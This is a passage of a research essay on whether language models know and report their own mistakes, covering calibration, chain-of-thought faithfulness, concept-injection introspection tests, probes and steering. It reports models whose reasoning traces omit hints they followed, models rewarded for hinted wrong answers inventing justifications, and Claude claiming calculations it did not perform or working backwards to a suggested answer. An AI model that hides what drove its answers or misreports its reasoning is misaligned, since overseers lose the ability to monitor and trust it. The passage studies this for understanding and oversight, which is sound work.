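The best-known early study is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and took the probability it assigned to "True" as its confidence. Large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. With training, models could also predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but those predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question.

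Chatbot users usually see a confidence score that the model writes out, which is cruder than a probability inside the network. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu and colleagues describes Dai's test of models such as GPT-5.2. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, more than 75 percent of the replies used just three values, which produces many ties like Model A's. A scale from 0 to 20 gave consistently more informative answers, so some of what looks like poor self-knowledge comes from how researchers ask.

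The survey's findings are mixed. Cash and colleagues found that models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. Pavlovic and colleagues found models underconfident on a coaching task. On a few tasks, such as predicting American football games, the confidence of commercial models separated right from wrong answers better than people's did, though these tests tended to have fewer than 50 examples. Prasad and Nguyen had models debate each other and found that both sides were often highly confident of winning. If each side gives itself a 75 percent chance, the chances add up to 150 percent, the same kind of contradiction as the election forecasts that added up to 120 percent.

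Models that reason better are not necessarily better at judging their own answers. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task, but reasoning models were no better at this than others. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning traces improved performance but made it harder for models to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Training small models on the traces of large ones also harmed this ability. Sha and colleagues used only tasks that involve manipulating digits, so their findings may not apply more widely. Still, Althoubi's results on agreement between samples are consistent with theirs, and the Model B example suggests that this happens because reasoning removes the mistakes that are easiest to doubt.

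AUROC has a weakness of its own, which is that it depends on the questions. On a mixture of trivial and nearly impossible ones, a model can score well just by recognising which questions look hard. Some researchers therefore use a ratio borrowed from psychology,

$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'},$$

where $d'$ measures how well a model tells right options from wrong ones in the task, and meta-$d'$ measures, on the same scale, how well its confidence tells its own right answers from its wrong ones. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence uses all the information behind the answers. Dai's written confidence scores gave ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92, while Wang and colleagues got about 0.85 to 1.05 from probabilities inside the network. The two studies used very different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. The choice of measure matters even more, because in one comparison by Cacioli, AUROC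 and this ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders.

Even a high ratio doesn't prove that a model is examining itself. A question about the capital of France is easy for almost everyone, and a model could report high confidence for that reason alone. Similarly, a model's explanation may describe how people usually solve a problem instead of how the model solved this one.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

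Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where researchers could compare a model's explanation with its process. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. An attribution graph showed two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits and found that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

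When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

Claude's explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, and it overlaps a little with what the network did, since both use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But Claude reported carrying a 1, while the graph showed a rough estimate instead. Anthropic suggests that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations but has to learn to do arithmetic without that guide, so nothing in its training forces the two to match.

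"How did you get that?" is also ambiguous. A person who remembered that 7 × 8 is 56 might answer by counting up in sevens to show that the answer is right. Claude may likewise have been justifying its answer instead of describing how it reached it. The graph captures only part of the computation, even for a prompt this short.

The company found a more troubling case with harder arithmetic. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was working out the square root of 64, and its internal features for that step were active. When it needed the cosine of a large number, however, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it. If the user also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

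Models sometimes report on their own decisions more accurately than this. According to Liu and colleagues' survey, Cash and Oppenheimer found that GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, while the older GPT-4o was not. Matching people is a modest standard, though, because psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

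### Hints that change an answer

Attribution graphs take hours of work for each prompt, so researchers often test faithfulness by changing the question instead. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another put the answer in what looked like data attached to the question. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was included, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned the hint.

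Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and R1 in 39 percent. For a more troubling group of hints, which included a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

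Here the reasoning trace and the answer agree, so a reader has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. In other cases, the trace reaches the right conclusion but the model then gives a wrong answer.

Anthropic then trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, expecting that a model which relied more on its trace would describe its reasoning more fully. The share of hints it mentioned rose at first, but levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time, and they often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

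These questions were easy enough that the models could answer them without writing out their reasoning. A model may be less able to omit the real reason for its answer when it has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. The results therefore show that a reasoning trace can omit an important influence, but the rates may not apply to long, difficult problems.

A 2026 repeat of the test on thirty models, including newer ones, made the rates harder to interpret. Every model still followed wrong hints some of the time, although recent Claude models did so less than older ones. The models mentioned wrong hints much more often than right ones, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Some of that difference is an artefact, because a model that failed a question once may solve it unaided on the second attempt and then has no use of a hint to report. Leaving out questions that a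 model sometimes solved unaided reduced the difference to 19 points. The rates also depended on which model judged the traces. Claude 3 Opus found far fewer mentions of hints than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same replies by R1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hints they followed, but the judge could see only summaries of their traces.

### Traces that help without describing anything

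Outsiders now usually see only summaries of a model's reasoning. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces. Researchers disagree about how much they would learn from those traces.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argues that a trace works like mumbling to jog one's memory. The words make the right answer easier to retrieve, but they needn't describe any reasoning. His laboratory found that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not harm a model's performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could sometimes serve in place of a trace. In another study, 30 to 60 percent of the steps in the traces of open models had almost no effect on their answers to mathematics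 questions.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says that some of the well-known negative results came from a quirk in now-obsolete models, and that OpenAI's models reason as a person would. Everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that findings from small open models may not hold for the best commercial ones.

The experiments with dots and wrong traces show that a trace can be useful without being true. The words can still matter, since Garcia's altered last lines and Tsui's added "Wait" both changed models' answers. But even a trace that influences the answer can be a poor description of everything else that influenced it.

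### What would count as introspection

*Introspection* here means a report about a model's own internal state that depends on that state. A report can be accurate without depending on that state. While working on the triangle problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident". This was true, but the model could have read the number in its own earlier text. The remark about possessed fingers could have come from human stories. Neither remark mentioned the likely cause, a memorised wrong answer.

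A plausible report can therefore come from general knowledge about people and models, or from the text the model has just read or written. Some tests exclude these sources better than others:

| Test | Could general knowledge explain success? | Could the visible text? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model how it got an answer | Yes | Yes |
| Ask how confident it is | Yes, if some questions look harder to everyone | Yes |
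| Compare its predictions about itself with another model's | No, if the other model knows as much | No, if both see the same text |
| Train it to have random preferences, then ask what they are | No | No, if none of its choices are in view |
| Plant a random concept in its internal activity, then ask about it | No | No, if it reports the concept before writing about it |

Even when a test uses measurements of a model's internal activity, the text the model sees may explain its answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B read sentences about everyday conduct, including one about telling a crying baby that you love her and another about telling her that you hate her. The original researchers sorted the sentences into two groups according to a measurement of the model's activity, then showed the model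 some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did well, apparently by reading its own activity.

But the groups largely matched whether the conduct was wrong, so the model could have worked out the labels from the sentences alone. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with a measurement based on randomly shuffled labels, unrelated to the sentences' meaning. Accuracy fell almost to what the model would get by always choosing the more common label. This was a severe test, because an arbitrary pattern in a model's activity may serve no function, in which case nothing would have led the model to learn to report it. The drop still shows that the original success needn't have involved introspection.

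They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The study asked models to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. With three possible labels, guessing would be right about a third of the time. On one version of the task, Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48 percent. A simple classifier given only the words involved, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the model's internal processing, scored 50 percent for Llama and 57 percent for Gemma.

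### Predicting one's own replies

Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict features of its own replies to questions it had not yet answered, and trained a second model to predict the same features from a record of the first model's replies. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that it drew on something beyond that record. Chen and colleagues' test of whether GPT-4 could pick out its own continuation of a text did not include a comparison with a second model trained in this way.

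As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, the first model may have an advantage because it can run through the hypothetical question internally and see the result. People do something similar when they tell themselves a joke to predict whether they will find it funny. This uses access that an outsider lacks, but it doesn't require the model to represent that it is in a particular state. The researchers had also trained the model for the task, and Liu and colleagues note in their survey that the ability was weak on difficult or unfamiliar tasks.

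Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether models without special training can report on themselves better than an outsider could. They asked models about grammar and about which word was likely to come next, then compared the replies with the probabilities the models actually gave to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of another, very similar model. The replies were often correct, so a test without the second model would have appeared to show an advantage. In separate work the same year, Song and colleagues proposed, as a general standard, that a model's report about itself should be more reliable than anything an outsider could work out with the same amount of computation or less.

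Plunkett and colleagues (2025) ruled out general knowledge as an explanation in a different way, by training models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report those weights accurately. Nobody could guess a random weight from how people usually decide, so this result is stronger evidence than GPT-5's explanations of its ordinary decisions, where a sensible guess might match the truth. But the models may have stored a fact about themselves during training and recalled it later, without observing their decisions as they made them.

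### Planting a concept in the network

To test whether a model can report something happening inside it at that moment, researchers can put it there themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models in experiments dating from 2025. The first step was to find a pattern of activity for a word $w$ by asking the model to talk about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words:

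$$v_w=h(w)-\overline{h(w')}.$$

Lindsey then added this pattern, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation, so that $h$ became $h+\alpha v_w$. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one.

A response counted as a success only if the model first said that it noticed something and then named the right concept. If it mentioned the concept first, it could have noticed it by reading its own words, as in a reply that denied any injection, drifted into talking about amphitheatres, and only then said that this was odd.

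At the best injection strength and place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 percent. Some failures closely resembled the gap between a model's commentary and its answer. With the pattern for "ocean" in its activity, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

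An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey therefore added the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often. The injection might also make the model more likely to mention the concept, and claiming to detect it was the easiest way to do so. When the prompt let the model talk about a concept of its choice even if it had detected nothing, the success rate was still 18 percent in 50 trials.

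The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot, however. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20 percent of trials without an injection and 42 percent with one. Only two of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Because the ability mostly appears when someone describes it in advance, it may have little effect in ordinary use.

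In an experiment closer to catching one's own mistakes, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 said it was an accident. But if Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model must have drawn on its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own. That kind of check could help a model catch a slip such as the repeated 48, but not a mistake that its earlier activity had fully prepared.

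### A planted thought or just something odd?

Other researchers have since reproduced the detection result in open models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Both often detected the injections. Neither raised a false alarm, but with only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10 and 6 percent. But the models frequently named the wrong concept, and they guessed "apple" especially often. "Apple" was also one of the most common guesses by a variant of Claude Opus 4 in Lindsey's trials without an injection. Detecting an injection therefore seems partly separate from identifying the concept.

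Training can improve a model's ability both to detect concepts and to name them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of additional training raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent. The trained model named the concept correctly 71.2 percent of the time, even for concepts that were not in its training, and gave no false alarms. This shows that a network can learn the task, but it is weaker evidence that the original model already had the ability, since training may have built a new mechanism just for this task.

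Singh and colleagues question what the models are detecting, because in Lindsey's experiment "someone has altered my activity" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often reported an injected thought in the new trials as well.

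That reply is understandable with only those two options, because the prompt had given the model an odd preoccupation and neither option let it say so. The researchers therefore reran the test with a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection. Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the simpler version and failed this one.

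Singh and colleagues could not run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't alter those models' internal activity. Lindsey found that the Claude models could name a concept planted while they read an unrelated sentence and still copy the sentence correctly, so they evidently did not mistake the concept for part of the text. But separating the concept from the text in that task is easier than identifying where an unusual influence came from, and nobody has reported the three-option test on a recent Claude model.

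Passing that test would not show how the model does it. Singh and colleagues describe a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever total activity exceeds a threshold. Its reports could be highly accurate and would depend on the internal state, but the program would not be examining its own thinking. Lindsey likewise accepts that the experiments offer only indirect evidence that Claude represents its own states, and that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised.

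A model may also detect more than it reports. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that in Qwen-32B, information about an injected concept appeared in the middle layers and then weakened before the model replied. It also describes an experiment in which suppressing the activity behind refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent, so most of the gain was real. Perhaps these models had learned to deny having inner states, and the denial hid an existing signal. It is still unknown whether that signal could be used to distinguish an injected concept from an odd prompt.

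## Measurements inside the network

A right answer may fade inside a network before the model replies, as the injected concepts did in Qwen-32B. If a model recommends walking to the car wash while its internal activity contains the answer "drive", the problem is in how it uses that answer. To show this, researchers would have to read the answer from the activity with a tool, use controls to rule out that the tool worked out the answer itself, and show that changing the activity changes what the model writes.

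### What a probe can show

A probe for a yes-or-no property is usually a weighted sum of the numbers $h$ in one layer of the network, squeezed into a probability by a function $\sigma$:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b).$$

Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

It isn't surprising if a probe can detect that the doors in a Monty Hall puzzle are glass, because the word is in the prompt. Even a probe that predicts the right answer, "stay" or "switch", may not show that the model inferred it, because the probe may have learned from its training labels that "glass" goes with "stay".

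One control is to train the same kind of classifier on the words alone, as Singh and colleagues did with "France" and "Rome". Another is to test the probe on puzzles that reveal the prize's location differently, such as with an open curtain. Even if the probe passes both, the model may not use the information, so the last step is to alter the network's activity. For Claude's "say 48" feature, researchers would suppress it and check whether the model then gives 24.

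Sometimes a probe finds that the model's internal state was wrong as well as its answer. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) examined small models trained on synthetic school mathematics. Their mistakes mostly came from internally marking a quantity as needed, or as ready to calculate, when it wasn't. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote its first step.

### Hazards in patients' messages

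In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues gave 400 short patient cases to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Physicians had judged that 144 did and 256 did not. Qwen's replies flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1 percent. A probe of the model's internal activity separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2 percent. The researchers subtract the first percentage from the second and report a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

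The AUROC and the detection rate measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above harmless cases, without deciding which cases to flag. The detection rate depends on that decision, and a model can reach 100 percent by flagging everything.

For a like-for-like comparison, the researchers could set the probe's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as Qwen did, 40 among the 256 harmless cases, and then compare detection rates. The published figures do allow a cruder comparison of accuracy. The probe classified 96.25 percent of the cases correctly, and Qwen classified

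$$\frac{65+216}{400}=70.25\text{ percent},$$

so the gap in accuracy is 26 points.

Some of this gap comes from how the researchers scored the replies. They used a program that searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt described Qwen's user as a care coordinator, so Qwen often wrote "the patient's healthcare provider" instead, which the program didn't count. A refined program raised the detection rate to 72.9 percent, which removes more than half of the reported 53-point gap. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, where a good reply might not mention a doctor or an ambulance.

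The mix of cases also made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those were hazards. The other 200 were real messages, and only 12 of those were hazards. A rule that labeled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 80 percent of the time, with an AUROC of about 83 percent. The probe did much better, so it must have detected more than the source of the message. Testing it on each source separately would show how much more.

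The probe's AUROC was 96.4 percent even at the earliest layer measured, where the network has done little processing. The words of the message therefore probably contained most of the information the probe used, and the probe learned from labelled examples which words mattered. Qwen had no labelled examples. The study is good evidence that the information was available in Qwen's activity, but much weaker evidence that Qwen had concluded that these patients were in danger.

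### Trying to correct the missed hazards

Basu and colleagues tested four ways of changing a model's activity. The first used Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through about 34,000 named medical concepts, which researchers can turn up or down. The other three used Qwen. One fixed 20 hazard-related features at the level typical of detected hazards. The remaining two calculated the average difference in activity between detected and missed hazards and added it to the model's activity while it was replying. These two have nearly the same formula and were applied one layer apart.

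| Change to the activity | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: detected-minus-missed direction, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: detected-minus-missed direction, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
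| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Switching off hazard concepts in Steerling should have made the model miss more hazards, but it corrected some misses and caused others. Switching off random concepts had a similar effect, so the edit seems merely to have disrupted the model. Fixing Qwen's hazard features changed no verdicts. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated, but fixing random features changed nothing either, so the edit may have been too weak to test this.

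The best method would raise the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80 and leave 76 percent of the misses uncorrected. These counts cover only hazards, so they don't show whether the method also caused false alarms.

That method did not directly strengthen the signal the probe had found, either, because it moved the activity from "missed" towards "detected". That direction only partly aligns with the one from "harmless" to "hazard" (their cosine similarity was 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction). The results show that these edits correct Qwen poorly, but not whether its replies depend on the signal the probe reads. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for a person to check, which would be useful whether or not the model uses the signal.

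### An agent in a grid

A move in a maze is easier to score as good or bad than a reply in words. In October 2026, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a small grid with walls, a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, wrote a reasoning trace and moved left, right, up or down. The main analysis covers 3,194 moves.

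The researchers used probes to estimate the model's *beliefs*: where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. To estimate how much it valued each state, they worked backwards from its moves. If $s_a$ is the state that move $a$ leads to and $g$ is the value of a state, they assumed that

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{g(s_a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{g(s_{a'})}}$$

and looked for the values that best predicted the moves. The *belief-action gap* is how much value the model gives up by not making the best move according to its estimated beliefs:

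$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}[g(s_{a'})]-\mathbb{E}[g(s_a)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that the probes consider possible. In an example that the researchers constructed, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up has 3.95. An agent that moves right therefore has a gap of 1.48.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes identified the model's location less accurately after reasoning. On states outside the probes' training data, exact matches fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make a model's moves more consistent with its beliefs without making those beliefs more precise.

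The gap can also shrink without the model choosing better moves. When the estimated location is vague, each move's value is an average over many possible squares, which tends to make the four values more similar and so narrow the gap. The estimated values were also not very accurate. They predicted 29 percent of new moves before reasoning and 45 percent after it, compared with 25 percent for guessing. A better fit to the model's moves after reasoning would itself reduce the gap.

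In a separate experiment with four rooms, the same kind of value estimate predicted the model's own moves 45.4 percent of the time. When the researchers trained it on the best moves instead, it predicted those 96.0 percent of the time, so the network's activity contained enough information to find a good move. But as with the glass doors, the estimate may have learned from its training labels how to get from a position to a move.

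The clearest evidence comes from three decisions where the model moved into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes. Across 15 states, its answers about neighbouring walls were always right, whereas probes were right 73 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the direction. A probe can evidently miss information that the model can report when asked. However, three selected cases can't show how often the model makes this mistake, and it may have computed the answer only when asked.

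### The point of commitment

The researchers interrupted 1,276 of the model's reasoning traces at many points and had it choose a move immediately. They defined *commitment* as the point after which this choice never changed. On average, the choice changed six times before commitment, which typically came about halfway through the trace. In traces where the model later stated its chosen move, commitment almost always came first, typically 523 tokens earlier.

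The model's answers to questions about the grid barely improved when it settled on a move, though they should have if it settled because it had corrected a mistake about the grid. In the 45 decisions with suitable data, accuracy was 82.8 percent before it settled and 83.0 percent afterwards, though the model became slightly less uncertain. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, only 14 came with any answer changing from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a best move to a worse one, all its answers were right both before and after.

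However, these questions covered only the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. The model's correct answers show that mistakes about its immediate surroundings explain few of its changes of mind, but not that it ignored information it had. A model can identify the open squares and still plan a bad route to the key.

Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move by adding one sentence to the trace saying that the second-choice move was correct. The model preferred that move every time if its confidence in the eventual move was below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time if its confidence was 95 percent or more. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 percent of cases. These results fit Garcia's finding that a planted last line can change a small model's answer.

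Editing the activity had much less effect. The researchers could predict how decided the model was from its activity over the last 12 tokens of the trace. But when they pushed that activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model chose that move 3.6 percent of the time, exactly as often as with a random push. When they replaced all the activity in those 12 tokens with activity from another decision, the model chose the other decision's move 20.8 percent of the time.

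A signal for whether the model has decided need not control whether it decides on "left". The model could also still use the rest of the trace, which the edits didn't change. Okcu and colleagues say that their negative results don't show that the information is unused, and that they had no edit known to work on this model for comparison.

### When a sound mechanism loses the vote

Changing the internal activity did correct the output in an experiment on closing brackets. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, on lines of code that needed one to four closing brackets. All the models could close one or two brackets, but most did badly with three or four, and every GPT-2 model scored zero with four.

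Many parts of a network contribute to each prediction, including its *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The prediction is roughly the sum of these contributions, so the researchers could check which number of brackets each head would predict on its own. One head in CodeLlama was right almost 100 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the whole model.

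Here is how a reliable head can lose, using invented numbers. Suppose it favours the right answer over a wrong one by 1 point, while ten unreliable heads each favour the wrong one by 0.15. The total is

$$1-10\times0.15=-0.5,$$

so the model gives the wrong answer. If we multiply the reliable head's contribution by 1.8, the total becomes $1.8-1.5=0.3$ and the right answer wins.

Rai and colleagues did this to real models, multiplying the contributions of the most reliable heads by between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three- and four-bracket questions from 0 to about 100 percent. Its accuracy on the easier one- and two-bracket questions was still almost perfect, so the boost didn't just make the model add more brackets.

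The improvement shows that the heads already carried enough information to produce the right answer, but the term "sound mechanism" overstates how general some of them were. Only four heads in GPT-2 XL reached 70 percent accuracy on more than one number of brackets, so at least six of the ten boosted heads did not. The researchers also chose the heads using labelled examples that differed from the test questions only in a three-digit number, and they acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit.

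The method failed for GPT-2 Small with four brackets, and the cause was not established. In arithmetic, it raised Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication from 14 to 35 percent, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on addition only from 82 to 84 percent. Heads that favor the right answer but are outweighed by other heads therefore can't explain every mistake.

### Syllogisms and beliefs

A related explanation applies to models that judge an argument by its content instead of its form. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, had GPT-2 Medium complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". The right continuation is C, but repeating the first sentence would give B. They found that some attention heads push the model towards B. Another head then suppresses B because it has appeared twice, and later heads bring in C, all before the model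 writes anything.

The researchers call such a group of components a *circuit*. They tested whether it was necessary by replacing its activity with an average and checking whether the preference for the right answer fell. They tested whether it was sufficient by doing the same to all the other heads. The circuit passed both tests with letters and with arguments about true statements. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", it was necessary but not sufficient.

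Kim and colleagues suggest that attention heads carrying world knowledge interfere with the circuit. Changing the subject of the argument, which should make no difference, weakened the model's preference for the right answer when the terms were words but not when they were letters. This supports some influence of content, though the effect varied widely between examples.

The sufficiency test is weaker evidence of interference than it may seem. If the other heads were mainly pushing the model towards wrong answers, removing them should have strengthened its preference for the right one. But the circuit alone did worse than the full model, so the other heads seem to have helped on balance. False premises also didn't harm every model. Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy fell from 81 percent with true premises to 70 percent with false ones, but Pythia-1B's rose from 31 to 43 percent.

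*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it tested edits to the network's activity. The edits were meant to separate whether an argument is valid from whether it sounds plausible. They reduced the influence of plausibility and made judgments of validity more accurate.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) treats both the syllogisms and the brackets as cases of interference, where better mechanisms are active but others outweigh them. It distinguishes interference from three other reasons a sound mechanism might not produce a right answer: the mechanism stays inactive, it receives a garbled version of the problem, or the model has too little computation to use it. GPT-4o's replies alone can't show which of these four causes explains its broken rhyme,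 or whether it has a sound mechanism for writing rhymes at all.

These measurements also give reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from one circuit. A network can have several ways to do the same task, so when a known circuit is inactive, another may be performing it. In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found that boosting either of two separate sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100 percent. A part that is unreliable on its own may also belong to a method that works. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit.

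### How far the tools have come

The models in these experiments are far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and some are very old. Tools for reading larger networks are improving. The *Jacobian lens* estimates which words a pattern of activity in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce later. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need examples labelled with the right answer, so there is less risk that it learns the task itself. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably identifies the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they present this work as preliminary.

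A May note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether altering the feature will change the model's behaviour. That could help explain why features that are easy to read are often poor tools for changing behaviour.

Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed to explain neural networks completely. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a shift towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months, because a complete explanation has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

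Anthropic shifted partly because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so a reader of its trace may miss more of what led to an answer. Tools that translate internal activity into text are more promising than a complete explanation, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

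## What it means to notice an inconsistency without acting on it

"Noticed" has several meanings, so even a perfect tool for reading a network wouldn't settle whether a model had noticed its own mistake. While Claude Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 instead of 24, it wrote that it was doing so by accident. It may have detected the error, or it may just have produced the kind of sentence that follows a mistake in human writing.

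### Three meanings of "noticing"

In the weakest sense, a model notices a mistake when it writes that something is wrong. Anyone who reads the text can confirm that it contains such a statement, here called a *remark*.

In a stronger sense, a model notices a mistake when it has an *error signal*, a pattern of internal activity that differs between right and wrong work. To show that one exists, researchers can train a probe on this activity to tell right work from wrong, controlling for the question's wording and difficulty.

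In the strongest sense of noticing, the signal can also change what the model does next. To show that a signal is *usable*, researchers have to strengthen or weaken it and check whether the model then corrects more or fewer mistakes, without giving up more right answers. Even a usable signal may not affect a particular answer if something else influences that answer more.

Noticing an inconsistency without acting on it would be, in Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring without control. Oh and Gobet (2025) suggest in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* that language models get stuck on poor approaches partly because nothing assesses the task before they start. They describe a system that would make this assessment, but they haven't tested it.

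### Mistakes that models correct without comment

A model can correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false sums such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning traces of four open models. In one case, the mistake led to an answer of $20 in the trace, but the model's reply gave the correct answer, $18. On grade-school mathematics, the three DeepSeek-R1 models in the study silently corrected the mistake like this in 55 to 78 percent of cases and openly corrected it in less than 6 percent.

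Silent corrections still occurred when the researchers hid the question, which suggests that the models weren't just ignoring the trace and solving the problem again. Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference in activity between runs with silent corrections and ordinary runs. Adding this difference to the models' activity made them better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. This is evidence of a usable signal, but the signal may partly reflect that a trace is unusual, because every silent correction came from a trace that had been tampered with.

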